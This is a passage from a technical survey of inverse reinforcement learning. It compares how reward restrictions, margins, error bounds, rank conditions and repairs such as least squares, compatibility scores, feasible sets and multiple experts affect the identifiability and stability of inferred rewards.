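| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.4 | None | Undefined, since the estimated set is empty |

With a margin of 0.2, the set is stable and the bound is loose, but with a margin of 0.8 the same error moves the set much further. When κ reaches g − β, the bound is exact. The estimated set then contains only rewards that give 1 in s+ and −1 in s− at every later stage, while the true set also contains rewards that give −1 in s+ at one of those stages. Even in this fairly easy case, keeping the estimate within 0.005 of the true chance with 95% probability takes about 38,000 observations of a1.

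The bound belongs to the same well-studied family as Hoffman's bound for linear inequalities, under which a point's distance from the solution set is at most a constant times the amount by which the point violates the inequalities. *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints* (2019) connects the reciprocal of this constant to the "distance to ill-posedness", roughly the smallest change in the data that makes a strict system lose its solutions. The largest achievable gap plays a similar role here. Hoffman's constant could give a sharper bound in some cases, but *Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility* (2026) notes that it is usually difficult to compute exactly. Data errors also change the inequalities themselves, a problem that *Characterizations of Stability of Error Bounds for Convex Inequality Constraint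 Systems* (2021) traces to work by Luo and Tseng and by Azé and Corvellec.

### Cases the bound does not cover

The bound assumes that the expert plays a single action in each state and stage. If an exactly optimal expert randomizes between two actions, those actions tie under r*, so mixing in r* can't correct an error in comparing them. A tiny error can then leave only constant rewards, as in the earlier example with two starting states.

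The bound also doesn't apply to the weak margin, because the average of two permitted rewards may violate it.

A less obvious problem arises when a comparison is a tie in the true environment but not in the estimated one. In the 11-stage example, s+ is absorbing, so both actions there have the same effect. Suppose one recording error in 1,000 observations makes it appear that a1, the expert's action, sometimes leads from s+ to s−, while a2 never does. The expert's choice in s+ is then optimal only if the future value of s− is at least as high as that of s+. The outcome reward violates this condition, and the nearest reward that satisfies it is at distance 1.

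Computing g only for the start state would not reveal the problem, because g would still be almost 1 there. If we also require the margin for the new comparison in s+, the largest achievable gap falls to at most 0.002. We should therefore leave a comparison out of the programme only if we have reason to believe that the actions are identical, not just because the margin matters more elsewhere.

A small g doesn't prove that the set is unstable, because the bound is only a sufficient condition for stability. If the estimate in the two-stage example is on the correct side of 1/2, the state-only set without a margin is exactly right, even if g is tiny. But one can't tell from the data alone that the estimate is on the correct side unless the error is small relative to g.

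### Rank and conditioning for noisy choices

For an entropy-regularised expert, the corresponding test uses a system of linear equations. For state-only rewards in the infinite-horizon setting, stack the conditions of Cao and colleagues for all actions other than the reference action into one system,

M v = b,

where M contains the differences in transition probabilities, γΔT(a), and b contains the differences in log-probabilities, λ·Δlog π(a). A state-only reward exists if appending b to M as an extra column does not raise the rank. If one exists, it is unique up to a constant exactly when M has rank n − 1.

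A singular value of M measures how strongly the matrix responds to a change in a particular direction. The rank of M is the number of non-zero singular values, so it doesn't show how close to zero they are. To judge stability, Cao and colleagues suggest the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, σ. They don't use the smallest because it is always zero, as M v = 0 for every constant v.

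If σ is tiny, a large change in v would hardly alter the expert's choices. Cao and colleagues make this remark about experts in two environments and add that it holds for their other uniqueness results.

A ratio close to 1 does not guarantee a stable inferred reward. In the two-stage version of the two-outcome example, only one comparison is informative. With the start state left out, M is the single row (ε/4, −ε/4), which has one non-zero singular value, so the ratio is 1, the best possible value. But a transition probability estimated on the wrong side of 1/2 reverses the inferred reward. This can happen because the entries of M are differences between transition probabilities that can be much smaller than the errors in the estimated probabilities.

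It is safer to compare σ with the error directly. Let E be the error in M and e the error in b, and shift v so that its entries average zero. If v̂ is the least-squares solution of the estimated system and σ̂ is the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, then

‖v̂ − v‖ ≤ ( ‖e‖ + ‖E‖ · ‖v‖ ) / σ̂,

provided σ̂ is not zero. This follows from subtracting the two systems. In the two-outcome example with the outcome reward and the reversed estimate, ε cancels and the right-hand side is 2√2 ≈ 2.8, which is exactly the distance between the values (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

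The estimate is much more stable in the earlier two-state environment, where action a always leads to state 1 and b to state 2. With γ = 0.9, σ is 1.8. If the expert plays b 60% of the time and we observe 1,000 choices in each state, the estimated difference in value between the states is about 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.05.

For time-homogeneous rewards over a finite horizon, the same test applies to the differences between the plans' expected visit counts. These differences have rank n − 1 exactly when the environment has full action rank. In Metelli and colleagues' time-homogeneous example, the only difference is (ε/4, −ε/4) up to sign, so σ again shrinks with ε. In the three-state example at horizon 7, the three paths listed earlier alone give a σ of about 0.63.

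Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a rank condition can fail in the same way with two experts. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount x, and all other actions have identical effects. For any positive x, the two environments together satisfy the rank condition, so perfect knowledge of both policies would identify the reward up to a constant.

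But the reversed reward, which is −1 in state 1, also fits both experts almost perfectly when x is small. For x = 0.01 and λ = 1, the second expert takes the action in question about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. Identifying the correct sign with 97.5% probability requires roughly 190,000 visits to state 0. Both rewards are state-only, so restricting the class to state-only rewards doesn't rule out the reversed one. In a new environment where the agent can leave state 1 by only one action, it would take that action about 34% of the time under the true reward and about 64% under the reversed reward.

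Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. They measure these angles between the spaces of all potential shapings in two environments. Any two such spaces share the constant rewards, so the smallest angle is always zero. If the second-smallest angle is large enough, a reward that nearly fits both experts also works well in any other environment. In the example with x = 0.01, this angle is only about 0.4 degrees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to a new environment if the largest angle between the old and new environments is small. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two angles to generate test environments that vary in how similar they are to one another.

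### The restrictions compared

The table covers both models of the expert. The exactly optimal expert plays a single action in each state and stage, and g is the largest gap achievable within the reward class. For the entropy-regularised expert, the bounds on the reward are wide enough to allow the observed preferences, and the "observed gap" is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the most common action's frequency to that of the second most common. For time-homogeneous rewards, the horizon is finite and the terminal reward is known.

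| Restriction | Expert | Can the set be empty? | Is the reward unique? | Is the set stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exactly optimal | No | No | Yes, if the estimated policy is right |
| None | Entropy-regularised | No | No, only up to potential shaping | Yes, but errors in small frequencies matter |
| State-only | Exactly optimal | No | No, unless only constant rewards fit | If κ is small relative to g |
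| State-only | Entropy-regularised | Yes | Up to a constant, if M has rank n − 1 | If the errors are small relative to σ; sampling noise usually empties the exact set |
| Time-homogeneous | Exactly optimal | No | No, unless only constant rewards fit | If κ is small relative to g |
| Time-homogeneous | Entropy-regularised | Yes | Up to a constant, with full access and full action rank | If the errors are small relative to σ; sampling noise usually empties the exact set |
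| Strict margin β everywhere | Exactly optimal | Yes, if β > 2 | Only if β = 2 | If κ is small relative to 2 − β |
| Strict margin β everywhere | Entropy-regularised | Yes, if β exceeds an observed gap | No | As without the margin, unless β is close to an observed gap |
| State-only or time-homogeneous, with a strict margin β | Exactly optimal | Yes, if β > g | Not if β < g | If κ is small relative to g − β |
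| State-only or time-homogeneous, with a strict margin β | Entropy-regularised | Yes | As without the margin | As without the margin, unless β is close to an observed gap |

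## What can be done when no restricted reward fits

With an entropy-regularised expert, sampling noise alone usually rules out every state-only or time-homogeneous reward. With an exactly optimal expert, requiring a margin can also rule them all out, and even without a margin, only constant rewards may remain. Dropping the restriction would bring back all the ambiguity. Instead, one can accept an imperfect fit, observe more experts, or keep every reward that fits and choose between them only when a decision requires it.

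### Accepting an imperfect fit

Cao and colleagues suggest a method for cases where no value function v satisfies the condition for a state-only reward, λ · Δlog π(a) = γ · ΔT(a) v for every action a. They propose using the least-squares solution, the v that minimises the sum of squared differences between the two sides, and putting it into their general formula for compatible rewards to get a reward f. This requires only the expert's policy, the transitions, the discount factor γ and λ.

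This reward still fits the expert's policy exactly, because the formula does so for any v, but it is no longer state-only. In state s, the two sides of the equation differ by f(s,a) − f(s,a0), the reward of action a minus that of the reference action. Least squares therefore makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action. With more than two actions, the result can depend on the choice of reference action. Measuring each action's reward against the average in its state would avoid this.

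In the earlier two-state environment, where action a leads to state 1 and b to state 2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, no state-only reward fits an expert who plays b with probability 0.60 in state 1 and 0.61 in state 2. State 1 requires v(2) − v(1) to be about 0.45 and state 2 requires about 0.50, so least squares sets it to about 0.47. The resulting reward still depends slightly on the action. It is about 0.02 lower for b than for a in state 1, and about 0.02 higher in state 2. Averaging it over the actions in each state gives a state-only reward that is about 0.47 higher in state 2 than in state 1. Under this reward, the expert would play b with probability about 0.604 in both states.

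Least squares can also select a single reward when the class is unrestricted and too many rewards fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then picks one of the compatible rewards by a least-squares criterion that weights each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. The paper bounds the error of this reward for finite samples, including when the transitions are unknown. Its error measure uses the same weights, so the reward may be badly wrong in states the expert rarely visits, and those states may matter most in a new environment. The paper also says that selecting one compatible reward doesn't remove the ambiguity.

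The corresponding repair for margins is a slack variable, as in the soft margin of Ratliff and colleagues. We require every alternative to be worse by at least β − ζ, rather than β, and minimise ζ ≥ 0. If the expert is exactly optimal and the largest achievable gap g is below β, the smallest possible ζ is β − g. In the 11-stage version of the two-outcome example, suppose the reward is state-only, the required first-stage margin is 0.8 and the estimated chance of s+ under a1 is 0.53. Then g is 0.6 and ζ is 0.2. The programme returns the outcome reward with three quarters of the required margin, whereas the strict version would return no reward.

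With either repair, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can still reverse the inferred reward. In the two-stage example, suppose a1 leads to s+ with probability 1/2 + ε/4 but the estimate is 1/2 − ε/4. For an entropy-regularised expert, least squares still gives the reversed outcome reward, with no residual. In the 11-stage example, an estimate of 0.47 also gives the reversed reward, and it needs the same slack, 0.2, as an estimate of 0.53. Penalising large rewards as well as misfit, as the soft margin does, avoids this sudden reversal, but only because the inferred reward is close to zero when the two actions are nearly alike.

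### Scoring rewards by the expert's loss

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, relax the fit by giving every reward a score,

score(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r).

Here J*(r) is the highest expected total reward any policy can earn from the start, and J_E(r) is what the expert's policy earns. A score of zero means the expert is optimal. The method estimates how much the expert would lose under a candidate reward, then accepts or rejects the reward by comparing that loss with a threshold.

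In one example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two. Neither is feasible, because the cake has the highest reward under both. But the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, which matches the intuition that the first is nearly right.

Lazzati and colleagues adopt the score mainly because learning the feasible set is impractical when there are many states. They prove this with a one-stage problem in which action a1 earns θ in every state and a2 earns 0. Every θ from 0 to 1 fits an expert who always plays a1, but only θ = 0 fits an expert who plays a2 in just one state and a1 elsewhere. To tell these experts apart, a learner has to observe the expert in every state. The score changes much less than the feasible set does. If all n states are equally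 likely at the start, θ = 1 scores 0 for the first expert and 1/n for the second, which is 0.001 for a thousand states.

When rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁵d · (d + log(1/δ))/η² samples to estimate the transitions, regardless of the number of states. Here η is the accuracy and δ is the probability of failure. With a separate reward for every state and action, it needs on the order of H³nk · (n + log(1/δ))/η² samples, about as many as learning the whole feasible set.

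In the two-outcome example, the score does remove the jump. Write D for r_2(s+) − r_2(s−). For a state-only reward, the expert's loss is max(0, −εD/4) in the true environment and max(0, εD/4) in the estimated one. The outcome reward has D = 2, so its score rises from 0 to ε/2, and no other state-only reward changes by more. If we accept every reward that scores at most τ, the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is

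max(0, 1 − 2τ/ε).

With a threshold of 0.05, for example, the two sets are identical for every ε up to 0.1 because both contain every state-only reward, including the reversed one. The threshold removes the instability because the sets no longer determine which outcome the expert prefers. This is harmless when the goal is to imitate the expert, but it is a problem when the goal is to predict the expert's choice after a2 improves.

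The score also depends on the reward's scale. Dividing the second muffin reward by 100 lowers its score from 1 to 0.01 without changing any preference, and a constant reward gets the best possible score, zero. Scores are therefore comparable only between rewards of similar size, and a low score does not show that the expert had a reason to act as it did.

### How much the misfit reveals

These repairs return a reward even if the reward class is wrong, so they could hide a mistake that an empty set would have exposed. However, the residual, slack or score measures the size of the misfit, which an empty set does not.

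The 21 conditions that a policy must meet in the case with 10 states and 4 actions can be used to test the state-only assumption, in what econometricians call an overidentification test. If the assumption is true and the transitions are known, the squared residuals, scaled by their sampling errors and correlations, should add up to about 21 in large samples. The total would exceed 33 only about 5% of the time, so a larger total is good evidence against the state-only class.

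A small residual is much weaker evidence for the class. In the two-outcome example, a state-only reward can fit with no residual even when the preference comes from the action itself. For an exactly optimal expert without a margin, the score doesn't help either, because the zero reward always scores zero. A residual can reveal a wrong class only if the expert's choices impose more conditions than the class has free unknowns.

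### Keeping every reward that fits

Another approach is to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards, called the feasible set, and leave the choice among them for later. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study this for a fixed data set. The learner can't try actions that are missing from the data, so even infinite data may not determine the feasible set. They therefore estimate an inner set and an outer set. With high probability, the inner set contains only feasible rewards and the outer set contains all of them.

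This approach is useful when a restriction is unstable. Suppose that, in the two-outcome example, the data are consistent with a1 leading to s+ with any probability between 0.48 and 0.58, while a2 is known to lead to s+ with probability 0.5. Applied to state-only rewards, the same idea gives an outer set that contains all of them and an inner set that contains only those with equal rewards in s+ and s−. The sets differ this widely because the data don't determine which outcome is better. When the whole range lies above 0.5, the two sets coincide.

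A set of candidate rewards doesn't determine which decision to make, however. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the choice depend on the intended use. Given a loss for each decision under each reward, they choose the decision whose worst loss is smallest. They call this loss the "uninformativeness" of the data because, if it is too large, the data don't narrow down the reward enough for that use.

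Suppose an exactly optimal expert played a1 when a1 had a 0.55 chance of reaching s+, and we have to choose an action after a2's chance of reaching s+ rises to 0.9. The table applies the rule to different sets of rewards, assuming the outcome rewards don't depend on the action. The last column shows the actual loss if the expert has the outcome reward.

| Set of rewards | Robust choice | Guaranteed loss | Actual loss |
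|---|---|---|---|
| State-only rewards that fit | a2 | 0 | 0 |
| State-only rewards that fit if the estimated chance is 0.45 | a1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| All state-only rewards | Each action half the time | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| All rewards that fit | a1 77% of the time | 0.62 | 0.54 |

With a correct estimate, the state-only restriction reduces the guaranteed loss from 0.62 to 0. But if the estimate is on the wrong side of 0.5, the guarantee of 0 is false, because it holds only if the set contains the expert's reward. The robust rule protects against ambiguity within the set but not against errors in the set itself. Using the outer set, which here is all state-only rewards, protects against both but raises the guaranteed loss from 0 to 0.35.

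The Rob-ReL algorithm has a narrower use, estimating how much better one policy is than another. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint of the range of possible differences. After a2 improves, the return of a1 minus that of a2 lies between −0.7 and 0 for the state-only rewards that fit, so the best estimate is −0.35, with an error of at most 0.35. Without the state-only restriction, the difference lies between −0.8 and 2.7, and the best estimate can be off by 1.75.

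If the task is to return a reward, the robust choice is the reward whose largest distance from any candidate is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this reward need not be feasible. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between a1 and a2, rewards are at most 1, and a2's reward is −1. Suppose also that a weak margin requires a1 to be either exactly as good as a2 or better by at least 1.5. The reward of a1 is then either −1 or between 0.5 and 1. The robust choice for a1's reward is 0, which violates the margin because a1 would be better by only 1.

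### Averaging over the feasible set

Planning for the worst case can lead to overly cautious decisions, and finding the worst case is often computationally hard. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, minimise the average loss instead. They take a bounded part of the feasible set and average all the rewards in it to get its centroid. Planning with this reward in the new environment gives the policy with the smallest average loss.

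This works because a policy's return is linear in the reward. For any reward, a policy's loss is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. When we average over rewards, the best achievable return doesn't depend on the policy we choose, and the policy's own return becomes its return under the average reward, or centroid. Minimising the average loss therefore means maximising the return under the centroid. The same argument holds if the new policy must stay within a budget, which their method allows.

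The result depends on how one weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen the expert. For example, if one action leads to a dead end and another leads to a junction with several dead ends, a random reward favours the junction more often than not. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct weights that favour none of the policies an expert might follow, and derive formulas for the centroids under both models of the expert and under the Boltzmann-rational model. They also give an algorithm that estimates the centroid from expert demonstrations alone.

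In the two-outcome example, the equally weighted centroid of the state-only rewards that fit is 1/3 in s+ and −1/3 in s−. If the estimate falls on the wrong side of 1/2, the signs reverse, so the centroid is unstable too. If the reward may also depend on the action at the start, the centroid is about 0.33 for a1 and −0.33 for a2, and only about 0.02 in s+ and −0.02 in s−. This centroid is stable, but it is close to an action reward, so a1 remains optimal under it even after a2 has improved. Lazzati and Metelli's weights would give different numbers, but an average over many rewards still reflects the chosen weights as well as the expert.

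### Adding experts instead of assumptions

Observing more experts with the same reward can replace a restriction on the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two entropy-regularised experts in different environments, or with different discount factors, and write the common reward in terms of each expert's policy and unknown value function. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state and action. With n states and k actions, that is nk equations in 2n unknowns. If these equations determine the value functions up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. The reward may depend on the action in any way, but the regularisation weight λ must be known.

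*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces this to checking the rank of a matrix. For every action a, the matrix contains I − γ₁T₁(a) next to I − γ₂T₂(a), where T₁ and T₂ are the two environments' transition tables. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations and the rank must be 19, which leaves 21 conditions for checking whether the experts share a reward.

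If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the rank condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. So a second discount factor can replace the state-only assumption. Where the condition fails, the second discount factor may still rule out some rewards, but it doesn't identify the reward up to a constant.

In the infinite-horizon two-outcome example with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, an expert with the outcome reward and an expert with an action reward of 0.9 for a1 both play a1 about 71% of the time. With γ = 0.5, the first expert would play a1 only about 52% of the time, because it cares less about the future, while the second expert's behavior would not change. Observing behavior under both discount factors therefore distinguishes the two rewards, although the level of the reward in the start state remains unknown.

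A small estimation error can still reverse the inferred reward. If the estimated chance of s+ under a1 is 0.45 instead of 0.55, the two policies correctly show that the preference comes from the outcomes, but the inferred reward favours s− over s+. To fix this, the new environment has to make the actions differ more.

As Cao and colleagues report, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing an exactly optimal expert in several suitably chosen environments identifies a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. The scale stays unknown because an exactly optimal expert can't reveal it. For example, suppose the expert chooses between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble that gives a good outcome with probability q and a bad one otherwise. The value of q at which the expert switches shows where the middling reward lies between the bad and good ones. Choosing each new q to halve the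 remaining range finds this value to within about 0.001 after ten environments. An error of 0.01 in the recorded probabilities changes the answer by 0.01, so this method is far more stable than inferring a preference from two nearly identical actions.

The table compares what the added data identify when the relevant conditions hold.

| Data | Expert | Reward class | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
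| Several chosen environments | Exactly optimal | State-only | Scale and a constant |
| Two environments or discount factors | Entropy-regularised | Any state–action reward | A constant |
| Two environments or discount factors | Entropy-regularised | Linear in features that can form a constant | A constant |
| Two environments or discount factors | Entropy-regularised | Linear in features that can't form a constant | Nothing |

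*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also gives results for linear rewards. These results combine a restriction on the reward with added data. The reward is easier to identify when there are fewer features. Small errors in the transitions can change the rank of a matrix, so the paper gives a separate condition for estimated transitions.

The same paper proves that no number of experts can identify the reward up to a constant if the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the rest of the state and the agent's actions. Adding a bonus for sunny days changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it never affects the agent's choices. This ambiguity is harmless for predicting behaviour in a new environment, as long as the agent can't influence the weather there either. The paper therefore also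 studies when a reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment, even if it isn't the true reward.

### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

The additional experts may not be optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* takes several demonstrators and a declared limit on how far each one falls short of the optimal return. It keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. These conditions are linear, so a linear programme can search the set.

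The limits are meaningful only on a fixed scale, so the paper requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. It also scales returns so that each is a weighted average of the rewards, which means no return can exceed the largest reward. A limit of 0.05 therefore never excludes a reward whose entries are all 0.05 or less, whatever the demonstrator does. With 10 states and 4 actions, the average entry is 0.025, so the limits have to be quite small to exclude much.

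Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards, and strictly shrinks it if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/m. Here m is the number of state–action pairs the earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of discounted time the new one spends on other pairs. A reward spread evenly over the m visited pairs makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the new one loses α/m under it, which exceeds its limit and rules the reward out. If the earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and the new one spends 30% of its discounted time elsewhere, its limit has to be below 0.015.

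The paper also shows that the demonstrators together can reveal what an optimal one would do. If some weighted mixture of them visits states and actions almost as often as an optimal demonstrator, and their limits are small, then every remaining reward makes that optimal demonstrator nearly optimal. A second guarantee instead requires every badly wrong reward to conflict with some demonstrator whose limit is nearly tight. By contrast, the paper constructs cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error even though the mixture is almost perfect. Its experiments on grid worlds and fine-tuning language models agree with these predictions.

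The guarantees depend on the declared limits being true. A limit that is too low may exclude the correct reward. The set of rewards still never becomes empty, because every demonstrator is optimal under a constant reward. A solver may therefore return a constant or nearly constant reward without any sign that a limit was wrong. To address the problem of constant rewards, the paper adds steps to select a more informative one, including an approach related to centroids, but these steps can't recover a reward that a false limit has excluded.
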